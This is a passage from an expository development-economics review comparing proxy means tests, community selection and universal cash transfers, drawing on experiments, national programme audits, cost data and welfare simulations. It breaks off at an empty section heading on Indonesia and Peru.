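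The travel cost alone can't explain who stayed away. A household in the middle of the distribution had a 3.6 per cent chance of success. Over six years that chance was worth about $28 before any discount for delay, far more than the $1.70 travel cost. The researchers' fitted model therefore includes an additional reluctance to apply, worth about $8 on average, which they interpret as a psychological cost.

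Making people travel farther to apply did not improve targeting. The researchers randomly placed some registration points 0.3 kilometres away on average and others 1.8 kilometres away. The nearer points drew 15 per cent more applicants, with no detectable change in the mix of rich and poor. The longer journey therefore mainly reduced the number of applicants, including poor ones.

Even with the better method, the programme missed 84 per cent of the poorest 5 per cent. About four in ten of them never applied, and the formula rejected most of those who did. The researchers estimated that interviewing every household would have reached somewhat more of the very poor than applications did, but would also have let in more of the better-off. They also estimated that requiring applications would reduce the poverty gap (the average shortfall below the poverty line) by 29 to 41 per cent more than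 the usual procedure would on the same budget, even after subtracting the costs to applicants.

*Targeting the poor*, a report on the wider project by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues for the research funder 3ie, adds that applications also cost the government less than the usual procedure. In another 200 villages in the project, the community helped to choose who would receive aid, and this method did less well at identifying the poor.

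### One round in a few hundred villages

The case for applications depends on poor people hearing about the programme. In the Indonesian villages, facilitators from a local organisation held meetings for the poor in each hamlet and explained roughly who would qualify. The researchers regard these meetings as part of the treatment. A national programme that set up registration points but held few such meetings could miss many eligible families, as Progresa did in urban Mexico.

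The experiments also observed each method only when it was new. In the 2012 study, an average of 44 days passed between the consumption survey and the selection, so neither the formula's data nor the villagers' knowledge had time to go out of date. Aiken and colleagues estimate that a formula's list would lose more accuracy in two years than the 3-point difference between the formula and the community meetings, though a community's list also goes out of date. Households had not yet been through several rounds and learned which answers or friends got their neighbours a place, so the experiments can't show how behaviour changes when selection is repeated.

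None of the experiments in Indonesia or Niger included villages where every household received a payment. Governments can use the results to rank the selection methods, but they need other evidence to decide whether to select households at all.

### Do the poorest gain the most?

All of these comparisons rest on the assumption that money does the most good in the poorest households. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) tested that assumption in rural western Kenya, using transfers from GiveDirectly, a charity Niehaus co-founded. GiveDirectly gave households about $1,000 each, three-quarters of an average household's annual spending, in three instalments over eight months. In villages chosen at random from 653, it paid every household with a thatched roof, 35 to 40 per cent of the population.

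The researchers had data on 4,749 thatched-roof households in villages with and without the transfer. From 16 traits of the kind found in a proxy means test, they predicted how much each household would consume per person without the money and how much the money would raise its total consumption. Because the villages that got the money were chosen at random, the difference in consumption between similar households in the two kinds of village estimates the gain. The researchers made the predictions with a machine-learning method designed for this purpose, which they applied to held-out households.

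Haushofer and colleagues then identified the half of households they predicted would be poorest and the half they predicted would gain most from a transfer. The two groups overlapped only in part. Without a transfer, the poorest half consumed 45 per cent less per person than the high-gain half. But the transfer raised consumption by 64 per cent more in the high-gain half than in the poorest half. The pattern was similar for income and assets.

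Which group should get the money depends on how much more an extra shilling is worth to a poorer person. Economists commonly assume that it is worth twice as much to someone who consumes half as much. On that assumption, a shilling is worth about 1.8 times as much in the poorest half, but the high-gain half gains about 1.6 times as many shillings, so the two effects nearly cancel. The researchers calculated this household by household for a range of preferences, including this one, and found that a planner trying to do the most good would choose at least as many of the high-gain households as of the poorest ones.

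Food security was an exception, since the poorest households reported larger improvements in measures such as skipped meals. Haushofer and colleagues attribute this to the questions, which measure food per person, whereas every household got the same sum regardless of size. The conflict returned when they looked at total food spending.

This weakens the usual interpretation of inclusion error. Paying a household slightly above the cut-off counts as an error when judged by consumption, but the money may do as much good there as in the household that missed out, so a method with a lower error rate is not necessarily better. Haushofer and colleagues note that village chiefs in Malawi gave subsidised farm supplies to households that could use them more productively than those a strict formula would have picked.

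The finding did not hold in Niger, where the formula's recipients were poorer than the committees' recipients and benefited at least as much from the programme. The Kenyan payment was a large lump sum, which a family can invest in a business or livestock, and a small monthly payment may produce a different pattern. All the Kenyan households in the study were also poor enough to have thatched roofs, so the results don't show that money would do more good among the well-off.

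Ranking households by expected gain would be harder than ranking them by poverty. The government would first need an experiment large enough to estimate gains for different kinds of household. It would also need the right model, because when the researchers used ordinary regression, the households it picked gained much less than it had predicted. Many people would also find the new choice of recipients hard to accept. The largest gains tended to go to big households headed by middle-aged adults, while households headed by the young and the old were more likely to be among the poorest. An elderly couple with no way of raising their income would rank low on expected gain even if they had the least to live on.

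## Audits of running programmes: who is left out in practice

National programmes, unlike the experiments in Indonesia and Niger, run for years on ageing registries and tight budgets. To audit whom they miss, researchers take a national household survey that includes a question about benefits and compare the recipients with the households the programme is meant to reach. Unlike a simulation, which captures only model error, an audit captures every kind of failure at once, from a shortage of places to a false answer on a form. However, the survey seldom shows which failure kept a particular household out.

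### How an audit works

*Hit and Miss* (Kidd and Athias, 2020) audited 42 benefits and registries in 25 low- and middle-income countries, using surveys from 2012 to 2018. Kidd and Athias wrote it for Development Pathways, a consultancy that argues for universal benefits, and the Church of Sweden helped to pay for it.

For each benefit, they looked only at households in the category it serves, such as households with children for a child benefit. They subtracted the payment from each recipient's income or consumption, so that the money itself didn't make recipients look better off, and ranked the households from poorest to richest. If a scheme aimed at the poor covered 20% of households, for example, they treated the poorest 20% as its intended recipients.

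In 2017, Indonesia's PKH covered 7 per cent of its category, households with children or a pregnant woman. Out of every 1,000 such households, 70 received the payment, so the intended recipients were the poorest 70. Only about 13 of those 70 got it, so the exclusion and inclusion errors were both 82 per cent. Because the target group is set to the size of the programme, a shortage of places can't raise this error. Kidd and Athias also report the share of the poorest fifth that each scheme missed, and a small programme does badly on that measure even if it selects perfectly.

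Surveys have weaknesses as audit data. A recipient who doesn't mention the payment to the interviewer counts as excluded. A family that was poor when the programme selected it, but has recovered since, counts as an inclusion error. Grosh and colleagues add that general-purpose surveys may include too few poor households to pick up small programmes. Kidd and Athias dropped three programmes in Kenya and Malawi for this reason, but kept two, in Ghana and Uzbekistan, that reached only about 1 per cent of households. A survey of 10,000 households would include about 100 recipients of a programme that size, so the error rates for these two programmes, which are among the highest, are also among the least certain.

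### Results for poverty-targeted schemes

The 29 programmes and registries that covered less than a quarter of their category missed between 44 and 97 per cent of their intended recipients. Twelve missed more than 70 per cent, and only six reached more than half. Schemes that used a proxy means test, including a few larger ones, missed 60 per cent on average. The last column of the table shows the share that a lottery for the same number of places would have missed.

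| Programme | Selection method | Coverage | Intended recipients missed | Missed by a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Bolsa Família | Means test | 14% | 44% | 86% |
| Peru, Juntos | Proxy means test | 16% | 46% | 84% |
| Philippines, Pantawid | Proxy means test | 23% | 48% | 77% |
| Vietnam, Poor List | Community | 11% | 49% | 89% |
| Mexico, Prospera | Proxy means test | 18% | 54% | 82% |
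| Pakistan, BISP | Proxy means test | 8% | 73% | 92% |
| Ethiopia, PSNP | Community | 12% | 81% | 88% |
| Indonesia, PKH | Proxy means test | 7% | 82% | 93% |
| Guatemala, Mi Bono Seguro | Proxy means test | 7% | 96% | 93% |
| Rwanda, VUP public works | Community | 2% | 97% | 98% |

Most of these programmes did much better than chance, but a few did not, and Guatemala's did slightly worse than a lottery. Kidd and Athias found that errors tended strongly to fall as coverage rose, with a correlation of −0.80, but some of that is arithmetic, because a lottery with more places also misses fewer people.

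No selection method was consistently best. Vietnam's list, drawn up by community leaders, was among the most accurate, while the community-based programmes in Ethiopia and Rwanda were barely more accurate than a lottery. Combining methods did not always help. In Tanzania, villagers proposed households and a formula then checked them. The formula rejected only 3 per cent of them, and the consumption levels of households on and off the villagers' list overlapped heavily.

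Brazil's programme had the lowest error of the 29, and it did not use a proxy means test. Applicants stated their income and officials checked it against government databases, though this mostly helps with people in formal jobs. Kidd and Athias credit the low error to quotas instead. Each municipality gets a number of places based on how many poor households it has, so the programme reached 28 per cent of households in the poor North-East and under 5 per cent in the richer South.

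The quotas put poor families in rich places at a disadvantage. In the southern state of Santa Catarina, Bolsa Família missed nearly 80 per cent of its intended recipients. Exclusion errors reached 75 per cent in parts of the Philippines and almost 90 per cent in parts of Mexico, where coverage was also low. Proxy means tests often contain a similar bias because many formulas give a weight to the region. A household in a better-off region then gets a higher score, and has a smaller chance of a transfer, than an otherwise identical household in a poorer region.

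### Brazil, Colombia and Mexico in 2026

In April 2026 the American Institutes for Research (AIR) published *Improving Access to Cash Transfers in Brazil, Colombia, and Mexico*, an audit of how many people met each programme's own eligibility rules but did not receive the benefit. Colombia's Familias en Acción left out 69 per cent of eligible people, Mexico's Benito Juárez scholarships 75 per cent, and Brazil's Bolsa Família about 28 per cent.

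Kidd and Athias had put the exclusion error of Familias en Acción at 59 per cent and that of Bolsa Família at 44 per cent, both in 2017, but their figures and AIR's measure different things. AIR's target group is everyone who qualifies, however many places the programme has. Its method gives a higher error than Kidd and Athias's when a programme has fewer places than eligible families, and a lower error when it has more. Brazil's lower figure may therefore reflect a larger programme as much as better selection.

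AIR's researchers also interviewed officials and experts and held discussion groups with people who did and did not receive the transfers. They attribute some of the exclusion to the programmes' design. The proxy means tests have statistical limits and rely heavily on what families declare about themselves, and families can't join a programme that requires a school, clinic or bank if their area doesn't have one. A Colombian researcher told them that sending a child to school can cost a family more than the transfer pays.

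Problems in delivery also exclude people. AIR lists badly designed survey forms, data-entry mistakes, incomplete databases and political interference with the lists. It also mentions complicated enrolment, demands for documents, poor communication, and the fares and lost earnings that applying involves. In Colombia, people without identity papers are under-represented among recipients, as are migrants, especially Venezuelans, and members of Indigenous, Romani and Afro-descendant communities. Female-headed households are under-represented in Mexico. In Brazil, the barriers are highest for Indigenous peoples, homeless people and quilombolas, whose communities descend largely from people who escaped slavery.

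AIR does not estimate how much each cause contributes, and it describes much of the evidence on remedies as qualitative or anecdotal. It recommends using several selection methods together and considers proxy means tests particularly effective among them.

### Which failures matter most

Most of the causes AIR identifies fit the four sources of exclusion: too few places, households that never register, out-of-date data and model error. The two exceptions are clerks or politicians altering answers, which produces wrong scores even when the formula is sound, and a lack of nearby schools, which may make a correctly selected family lose the transfer.

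A targeting formula can select only households that are registered. Guven, Yeachuri and Almenfi (2025), in *Global Insights on Social Registries*, surveyed 131 countries for the World Bank and found national social registries in 62, holding data on more than 1.1 billion people. The average registry covers about 41 per cent of its country's population, and coverage ranges from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent. The median, calculated from their country figures, is about 34 per cent. In sub-Saharan Africa the average is 27 per cent.

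A registry does not need to cover everyone. Brazil deliberately keeps its registry at around half of the population because better-off people do not need to be in it. But a registry that covers 27 per cent of people in a country where 40 per cent are poor must omit almost a third of the poor, even if everyone registered is poor.

*Finding the Poor vs. Measuring their Poverty* predicted that Indonesia's national targeting registry would cut the share of the richest 40 per cent of households receiving health insurance benefits from nearly 40 to 25 per cent. Many eligible households would still miss out, largely because enumerators had not interviewed them. In the study's simulations, interviewing more households before applying the formula significantly reduced the number missed.

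Many programmes also rely on old data. Guven and colleagues found that countries relying wholly or partly on mass registration surveys update them every 3.7 years on average, and that funding and logistical problems often delay the updates. Kidd and Athias reported in 2020 that neither Pakistan nor the Philippines had repeated its registration survey since 2009, and that parts of Mexico had gone more than ten years without a new one. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Philippines and Uganda could not use their registries for emergency aid because the data were out of date. Governments are responding by letting people register or update their details at any time. Of the 59 countries with data on this, 23 now rely on such registration or on links to other government databases.

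Pakistan's programme, BISP, allows a rough comparison of these sources with model error. Kidd and Wylde's simulation for Pakistan assumed that every household was registered and every answer was current, and it missed 67 per cent of the poorest tenth. In the real programme, enumerators interviewed 85 per cent of households. If the poor were as likely as anyone else to be interviewed, the programme would have found 85 per cent of the 33 per cent that the formula could identify, or 28 per cent, and missed 72 per cent. The audit, which used a 2015 survey and 8 per cent coverage, found that the programme missed 73 per cent.

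The match is partly luck, because the simulation and the audit used different surveys and slightly different quotas, and the match leaves almost no error to attribute to answers being six years old. Still, it suggests that the formula accounted for most of the error in Pakistan. Better administration would have helped only a little there, but a better formula, if one were possible, could have helped a lot. In Indonesia, where the registration survey reached about 40 per cent of households, a better formula would have helped less without more interviews.

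### How much of the exclusion is rationing

World Bank economists argue that in poor countries, most exclusion results from a shortage of places. Grosh and colleagues write that when a budget covers only some of the poor, a poor family that the formula rejects is no worse off than the many poor families left out because there was no money. In Sierra Leone, poor people outnumbered recipients of social assistance by more than ten to one, and in Madagascar by more than twenty to one. Under such a budget, reducing inclusion error matters mainly because it frees places for the poor.

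In PKH, rationing accounts for about three-quarters of the exclusion of the poorest fifth, and poor selection and delivery account for the rest. For every 1,000 households in its category, 200 were in the poorest fifth and PKH had 70 places. Even perfect selection would have left 130 of the 200 without a transfer. PKH actually left out 170, or 85 per cent.

Rationing doesn't explain why PKH missed 82 per cent of its intended recipients, because Kidd and Athias had already removed its effect by limiting the target group to the poorest 70 of every 1,000 households, the same as the number of places. But the figure makes the selection look worse than it was, because it treats giving a place to a household just above the poorest 7 per cent as the same mistake as giving one to a rich household. About 30 of the 70 recipients were in the poorest fifth, roughly twice as many as a lottery would have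 chosen. The World Bank reported that 70 per cent of PKH's recipients were in the poorest 40 per cent of the population, but this doesn't show how many poor households were left out. At that rate, 49 of the poorest 400 households got a place and the other 351 got nothing.

The same calculation for other programmes in the audit gives very different answers:

| Programme | Coverage | Poorest fifth missed | Missed even with perfect selection | Added by selection and delivery |
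|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana, LEAP | 1% | 97% | 95% | 2 points |
| Indonesia, PKH | 7% | 85% | 65% | 20 points |
| Pakistan, BISP | 8% | 79% | 60% | 19 points |
| Peru, Juntos | 16% | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Mexico, Prospera | 18% | 56% | 10% | 46 points |
| Philippines, Pantawid | 23% | 46% | 0% | 46 points |
| India, Below Poverty Line list | 36% | 51% | 0% | 51 points |

The World Bank's argument holds only for the small programmes. Pantawid had enough places for every household in the poorest fifth of its category but missed 46 per cent of them. India's list, which officials use to decide who qualifies for several benefits, had nearly twice as many places as there were households in the poorest fifth but missed half of them, probably partly because of corruption. Grosh and colleagues accept that when the budget is large enough for all the poor, exclusion comes from the delivery system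 or the selection method.

Rationing is most severe in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Schnitzer, Della Guardia and Lake (2022) report that cash transfers there typically cover less than 5 per cent of the population, while 40 per cent or more are poor. At those rates, even a perfect targeting method would miss at least 87 per cent of the poor. Their World Bank note, *Targeting in Ultra-Poor Settings*, compares 18 proxy means test and community selection schemes in Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Chad, Mali, Niger and Senegal, most of them in rural areas that the programmes had chosen because they were poor. The median proxy means test gave the poorest households 20 per cent more money than a random allocation would have, and the median community selection gave them 6 per cent more. Most schemes of either kind did no better than chance at finding households short of food.

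*Targeting Social Safety Nets* (Schnitzer and Stoeffler, 2024) examines nine Sahel programmes as officials ran them. Proxy means tests selected households with lower consumption than community selection did. But on measures that count how far each household is below the poverty line, they did little better than community selection, a lottery or an equal payment to everyone, because nearly everyone in these villages is poor. In one Chadian programme's villages, more than 97 per cent of households were below the poverty line and 40 per cent received the transfer. At that coverage, any selection method would have left out at least 58 per cent of poor households, and the households selected differed little from their neighbours.

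Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that expanding coverage would reduce poverty far more than refining the selection method, and Premand and Schnitzer came to a similar view after their experiment in Niger. PKH's figures also support expanding coverage. With perfect selection, PKH's 70 places would reach 70 of the poorest 200 households. A programme with 200 places and the 55 per cent error that Kidd and Wylde simulated for Indonesia at that size would reach 90, before any losses in delivery. It would cost almost three times as much if each household got the same amount.

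Budgets can also shrink. *Panic as millions get netted out of social protection* (Pembamoyo, 2026) reports that foreign donors paid for 95 per cent of Malawi's social protection budget over the past five years and are now withdrawing. Kidd and Athias, however, do not treat the budget as fixed. They see low coverage partly as a sign of weak political support, and argue that universal schemes are more popular because targeted ones exclude most of the population, a claim their audit doesn't test.

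### Why universal schemes miss so few

Kidd and Athias audited four universal schemes. Mongolia's child benefit missed 2 per cent of children overall and 1 per cent among the poorest fifth. Georgia's old-age pension missed 1 per cent of older people overall and zero per cent among the poorest fifth. Bolivia's pension, Renta Dignidad, missed 8 per cent both overall and among the poorest fifth. Bolivia's school stipend missed 8 per cent of eligible pupils overall and 6 per cent among the poorest fifth.

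Universal schemes owe part of this success to how they define the target. They aim to reach everyone in a category, so their exclusion error is 100 per cent minus their coverage, and they cannot misrank households because they do not rank them. A rich pensioner does not count as an inclusion error either. In the district of 1,000 households described earlier, where the target was the poor, a universal transfer had an inclusion error of 80 per cent.

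The definition also leaves out poor people outside the category a programme serves. Devereux, Masset and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the Targeting Effectiveness of Social Transfers*, distinguish errors of eligibility from errors of poverty. Judged by eligibility, a pension fails only if it misses someone over the qualifying age, but judged by poverty it also fails every poor person who is too young. Suppose 60 of the district's 200 poor households include someone over 60. A pension that reached 92 per cent of them, as Bolivia's does, would help 55 poor households and miss 145, an exclusion error of about 72 per cent by the poverty standard. Bolivia's stipend goes only to children who attend public schools, so a child too poor to go to school does not count as excluded by the eligibility standard.

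The audit also measures the targeted schemes' errors only within each scheme's eligible category. PKH's error rate, for example, leaves out poor households without children. The fair comparison is therefore within a category, where the universal schemes reached nearly all of the poorest because they had places for everyone, while most targeted schemes reached fewer than half. Kidd and Athias acknowledge that universal coverage costs more, and they did not compare schemes with equal budgets.

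South Africa's grants are an intermediate case, with a simple means test to screen out the better-off. The Child Support Grant covers 71 per cent of children. It missed 13 per cent of the poorest 71 per cent of children, but Kidd and Athias found no exclusion among the poorest fifth. Some of the children who missed out had no birth certificate. Screening out the rich is easier than picking out the poorest, because South African incomes differ little across the lower 80 per cent of the population and rise steeply only near the top.

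Poor delivery can exclude people even when a programme does not rank them by need. In Georgia, the few people without the pension were mainly well-off and may not have bothered to claim it. In Bolivia, the 8 per cent who were missed were spread evenly from rich to poor, which suggests obstacles such as missing identity papers, although the survey did not record the reasons. Mexico and Vietnam each offered a pension, with no poverty test, to older people who had no other state pension. Mexico's, which started at age 65, missed 40 per cent of those entitled to it, and Vietnam's, which started at 80, missed 48 per cent.

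## Accounts of administrative cost: what it takes to find the poor

Universal schemes spend more on payments, but a targeted programme has to spend money on finding its recipients. The government pays for the consumption survey, the household questionnaire, the calculation of scores and the staff who handle disputes, and it has to repeat much of this every few years. Critics of targeting say this work uses up money that should go to the poor, while the World Bank considers the cost small. Both sides have figures to support them, and the figures differ mainly because programmes vary in how many households they examine for each one they pay, and in how much they pay each recipient household.

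### What each step costs

In a large programme, most of the money goes on the household questionnaire. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022), a study of an anti-poverty programme in Afghanistan, collected screening costs from three earlier studies. A screening cost is the cost of the data that decide eligibility, per household examined:

| Country | Proxy means test | Community selection |
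|---|---|---|
| Honduras | $2.62 | $1.67 |
| Indonesia | $2.70 | $1.20 |
| Peru | $3.05 | $1.90 |
| Senegal | | $3.20 |
| Mali | $4.00 | |
| Burkina Faso | $5.69 | $5.60 |
| Niger | $6.80 | $5.40 |
| Chad | $9.50 | |

The median for the proxy means test is $4. The study reports a median of $2.20 for community selection, but the six figures it lists have a median of $2.55. These figures all exclude fixed costs, such as the cost of designing the system.

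Community selection can cost more than household interviews. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) reports the researchers' own spending on a GiveDirectly programme in southern Bangladesh. A 15-minute interview cost about $1.25 per household, compared with $2.33 for the community meetings. The meetings also had higher fixed costs for training and equipment, at $19,300 compared with $6,300 for the interviews.

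National registries tend to cost less than the $4 median. *Evidence Base for the Costs of Poverty Targeting*, part of the World Bank's 2022 book on targeting, reports that most cost $1 to $3 per household, with Pakistan's at $1.40 and Malawi's at $1.74.

The consumption survey costs far more per household because the interviews are much longer. Aiken and colleagues cite a range of about $50 to $500 per household for nationally representative surveys, or $200,000 to more than $4 million in total. Their own survey of 5,000 households in one district cost only about $10 per household. The formula needs only a few thousand such interviews however large the programme is, so a $1 million survey adds 10 cents per household if the government screens 10 million households and $5 if it screens 200,000. Many governments run these surveys anyway to measure poverty.

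Renewal and appeals are harder to cost. Devereux and colleagues quote a 2008 study of Zambia which found that programme budgets seldom show what each process costs. If enumerators go door to door again, renewal should cost about as much as the first round. Some governments instead check what families declare against tax, pension and vehicle records, but linking the databases also costs money. Brazil's registry cost about $2 per household in 2010–13 and $6.70 after officials connected it to ten other databases. The World Bank book reports that these checks removed 1.3 million people from Bolsa Família in 2019 and saved about $350 million, which is a gain only if those people were ineligible.

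### The cost of finding one recipient

A programme pays to examine every household it considers but makes transfers only to those it selects, so the screening cost per recipient is the cost per household examined divided by the targeting quota. At $4 per household and a quota of 20 per cent, the programme examines five households, at a total cost of $20, for each recipient. The cost per recipient rises to $40 with a quota of 10 per cent and $80 with a quota of 5 per cent.

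Whether $20 is a lot depends on how much the recipient gets. The table uses a 20 per cent quota and the lowest, median and highest costs above for a questionnaire:

| Cost per household examined | Cost per recipient | Share of a single $40 payment | Share of $300 | Share of $300 a year for three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25 (Bangladesh) | $6.25 | 16% | 2% | 0.7% |
| $4 (median) | $20 | 50% | 7% | 2% |
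| $9.50 (Chad) | $47.50 | 119% | 16% | 5% |

Screening for the Afghan programme would have cost a lot per recipient but little relative to the benefit. Only about 6 per cent of households qualified, so the programme had to examine about 17 for each one it helped. At $4 per household, screening would have cost $67 per recipient, or about 4 per cent of the $1,688 that each received in livestock or another productive asset, cash, training and other help. In the 2012 Indonesian experiment, by contrast, the formula cost $2.70 per household, or $9 per recipient at the 30 per cent quota, three times the $3 that each recipient got.

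Comparing the screening cost with the transfer requires the same kind of dollar for both. GiveDirectly's payment in Bangladesh was worth about $300 at the market exchange rate but $955 in purchasing-power dollars, which adjust for lower local prices. Comparing a $4 interview, priced at market rates, with the $955 would understate the cost of screening relative to the transfer by more than two-thirds.

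That programme had a budget of about $5 million and examined about 100,000 households. Aiken and colleagues calculated that a proxy means test, including the consumption survey, would have cost $177,900, or 3.6 per cent of the budget, leaving $229 for each of 21,000 recipients. Without the household interviews, which phone-based prediction does not need, each would have got $236.

They repeated the calculation for a programme in Togo with a similar budget, which screened 207,000 households and paid 29 per cent of them. They report that screening cost $4 per household, but their total of $311,650 matches the Bangladeshi cost of $1.25. At $4, the total would be about $881,000, or 18 per cent of the budget, and the payment would fall from the $78 they calculate to about $69.

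Bangladesh has 41 million households, so a nationwide questionnaire would cost about $51 million at $1.25 per household and $164 million at $4. According to Aiken and colleagues, the government's cash programmes typically have budgets of $10 million to $300 million, so the smaller ones could not pay for their own screening. If three programmes shared the $164 million registry for three years and split the cost equally, each would pay about $18 million a year.

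Examining fewer households also saves money, though it may leave out more of the poor. When Indonesia expanded PKH, enumerators interviewed about 35 per cent of households to find roughly the poorest 5 per cent, or seven households for each one enrolled. At $2.70 an interview, this cost $19 per recipient family, about 2.4 per cent of the $780 that a family received over six years.

### Why estimates run from 1 to 30 per cent

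*Successful Targeting?* (Dutrey 2007), a paper for the United Nations Research Institute for Social Development, presents the cost of targeting as one of the main arguments against it. Dutrey cites a 2003 study that put administrative costs in low-income countries at 30 per cent for targeted programmes and 15 per cent for universal ones. Older comparisons from rich countries also found that targeted programmes cost more to administer. In Britain, administration took 5 to 15 per cent of spending on means-tested programmes and 3.5 per cent on universal ones. In the United States, it took 13 and 2.5 per cent.

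*Evidence Base for the Costs of Poverty Targeting* reviews ten social registries and reaches the opposite conclusion. Most cost between 1 and 3 per cent of the annual transfers, but the new registries in Mali and the Republic of Congo cost 7 to 8 per cent.

Part of the gap arises because Dutrey's percentages cover all administration, including payments and staff, whereas the World Bank's cover only the registry. The 30 and 15 per cent figures are also assumptions used in a simulation, and the British and American figures come from means tests that check actual incomes, which takes more work than scoring a questionnaire.

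The World Bank's percentages compare the unit cost of a registry with the annual benefit from the largest programme it serves. If the unit is a registered household, as it is in the rest of the discussion, the comparison leaves out the cost of assessing households that receive nothing. A registry that costs 2 per cent on this measure would cost 10 per cent of a year's transfers if the programme paid only a fifth of the registered households. Using the registry for several years, or for several programmes, would lower that share.

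Earlier studies mostly used the cost-transfer ratio, the administrative cost of delivering one dollar to a recipient. The ratio is hard to compare across programmes because it falls as payments get larger and as set-up costs are spread over more years. A programme can therefore improve its ratio by raising the benefit, without getting any better at finding the poor. Caldés, Coady and Maluccio examine such comparisons in *The Cost of Poverty Alleviation Transfer Programs*, using cost data from three Latin American programmes.

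Houssou and Zeller (2011), in *To target or not to target?*, used survey data from Malawi to compare selection by household indicators with universal provision and with the methods the country then used for farm subsidies. They concluded that selection by indicators might be worth the extra effort.

Administration usually takes 5 to 10 per cent of a cash programme's budget, according to a 2008 World Bank review. In a sample of middle-income countries that Devereux and colleagues cite, targeting took about 4 per cent of total costs but between 25 and 75 per cent of administrative costs.

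The share of people who are poor determines how much screening is worth paying for. Devereux and colleagues point out that if 80 per cent of a population is poor, a universal transfer already sends 80 per cent of its money to the poor. A targeted programme that spends more than 20 per cent of its budget on selection gives the poor a smaller share than that, even if it selects perfectly.

The limit is lower with a real formula. In the Niger experiment, 85 per cent of all households were poor, as were 93 per cent of those the formula selected, so the formula would send more money to the poor than an equal payment to everyone only if screening took less than about 9 per cent of the budget. At Niger's $6.80 per household and a quota of 40 per cent, screening costs $17 per recipient, or about 4 per cent of the $410 that each received over two years. That is below the limit, but only because the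 payments were fairly large. If each recipient had received $100 in total, screening would have cost 17 per cent of the transfers, which is above the limit.

Spending less on selecting recipients can also make the selection worse. A comparison of income support programmes in Eastern Europe and Central Asia found that those with higher administrative costs sent more of their benefits to the poorest fifth. The comparison covered only about half a dozen programmes, and it doesn't show that the extra spending caused the better results.

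### The costs that universal programmes keep

A child allowance for every family still needs a register. Officials have to confirm each child's age, identify the responsible adult and record where to send the money. They also have to make the payments, answer complaints and audit the accounts. Devereux and colleagues quote a 2007 paper in which Standing, an advocate of universal benefits, put the cost of running Namibia's universal pension at about 30 US cents per person a month. Standing called this remarkably low compared with other systems.

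A universal programme pays more people, so its total delivery costs can exceed the cost of targeting. Suppose that paying a household costs $3.60 a year, the Namibian figure. In a community of 100 households, a universal programme would spend $360 a year on delivery. A targeted programme with a quota of 20 per cent would spend $400 on screening at the start and $72 a year on delivery. Over three years, the universal programme would spend $1,080 on administration and the targeted one $616, although the targeted programme would spend more per household paid ($31 against $11).

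A comparison from Tanzania shows how hard it is to separate the cost of selecting recipients from the cost of paying them. *Challenging the Efficiency of Mixed Payment Methods* (2025) found a cost-transfer ratio of 12 per cent in the government's targeted programme and 9.8 per cent in a universal pension pilot. But the government programme was in a city and paid partly electronically and partly in cash, while the pilot was in rural areas and relied on community members to hand out cash. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

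Administrative cost also depends on a programme's size. The International Rescue Committee's *New evidence shows how to stretch humanitarian dollars and save more lives* (2025) summarises 70 studies of cash programmes in 29 countries, which found that delivering cash on a large scale was significantly more efficient. This favours universal programmes, which can spread their fixed costs over more recipients.

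### What applicants pay

Programme budgets leave out the time people spend being assessed. Aiken and colleagues estimate that including the value of this time would raise the cost of a proxy means test by about 9 per cent, and the cost of community selection by 94 per cent for the households that attend the meetings. The increase is larger for community selection because the facilitator's time is shared among all the households being ranked, while everyone who attends has to sit through the whole meeting.

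Applying at an office takes time and money. South African caregivers who qualified for the Child Support Grant but did not receive it told researchers that fares to the office were $2.30 to $3.70, and most needed several trips. The government has since simplified the process. In the Indian state of Karnataka, pension applicants had to submit several proofs and certificates to a village accountant, and many widows and older people who couldn't read relied on a middleman to prepare the claim. In Uruguay, almost 22 per cent of the households eligible for an emergency cash programme never applied, mainly because of the cost and trouble of doing so.

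Rejected applicants bear these costs too. If an application costs $1.70, as it did in the Indonesian villages, and one applicant in five succeeds, applicants together spend $8.50 for every place awarded. A programme that saves money by closing offices or cutting staff may pass the cost on to applicants through longer journeys and queues.

Universal programmes do not remove these costs. Nepal's child allowance has no poverty test, but *Evidence Base for the Costs of Poverty Targeting* reports that families in remote areas have to travel to register, many children have no birth registration and the paperwork is complicated. The allowance is also small, which makes the journey less worthwhile. Spreading a fixed budget over every family makes each payment smaller without reducing the cost of travelling to register.

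## Spending the same budget on some or on everyone: welfare simulations

Screening takes only a few per cent of the budget when payments are large, so the choice between targeted and universal transfers depends mostly on how much good the payments do. Error rates don't measure this, so economists simulate each selection rule on the households in a survey, using the same budget each time. They add the payment to the consumption of every selected household, then total the welfare of all households, including those that got nothing.

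### What a dollar is worth

Adding up welfare requires a rule for how much a dollar is worth to people at different levels of consumption. A common choice is

u(c) = c^(1−s) / (1−s)

Here c is a household's consumption after the transfer, and s sets how fast the value of extra money falls as consumption rises. An extra dollar adds c^(−s) to the total. If s is 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone. If s is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of c, and a dollar is worth twice as much to a household that consumes half as much. If s is 3, it is worth eight times as much to that household.

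Suppose one household lives on $2 a day and another on $4, and the government has $1 a day to spend. With s at 3, the gains in welfare, multiplied by 1,000, are:

| Use of the dollar | Gain in welfare |
|---|---|
| All to the poorer household | 69 |
| 50 cents to each | 52 |
| All to the better-off household | 11 |

A formula that always picked the poorer household would beat the equal split, but one that made mistakes would have to be right about 69 per cent of the time to match it. The required accuracy rises with the budget, so a larger budget strengthens the case for splitting the money equally. If the government had only a cent to spend, a formula slightly better than a coin toss would be enough. With $4 to spend, even a perfect choice would only match the split, since either way one household would end up with $6 and the other with $4.

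The best coverage can also lie between the extremes. In the district of 1,000 households described earlier, suppose that poor households consume 100 a month and the others 200. Selecting 400 households and paying each 25 would raise welfare by 32 per cent more than paying 10 to everyone. Selecting 200 and paying each 50 would raise it by 21 per cent more than the universal payment. Choosing the 200 by lottery would raise it by 31 per cent less, because each extra unit of money adds less to a household's welfare as the payment grows.

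### Indonesia and Peru

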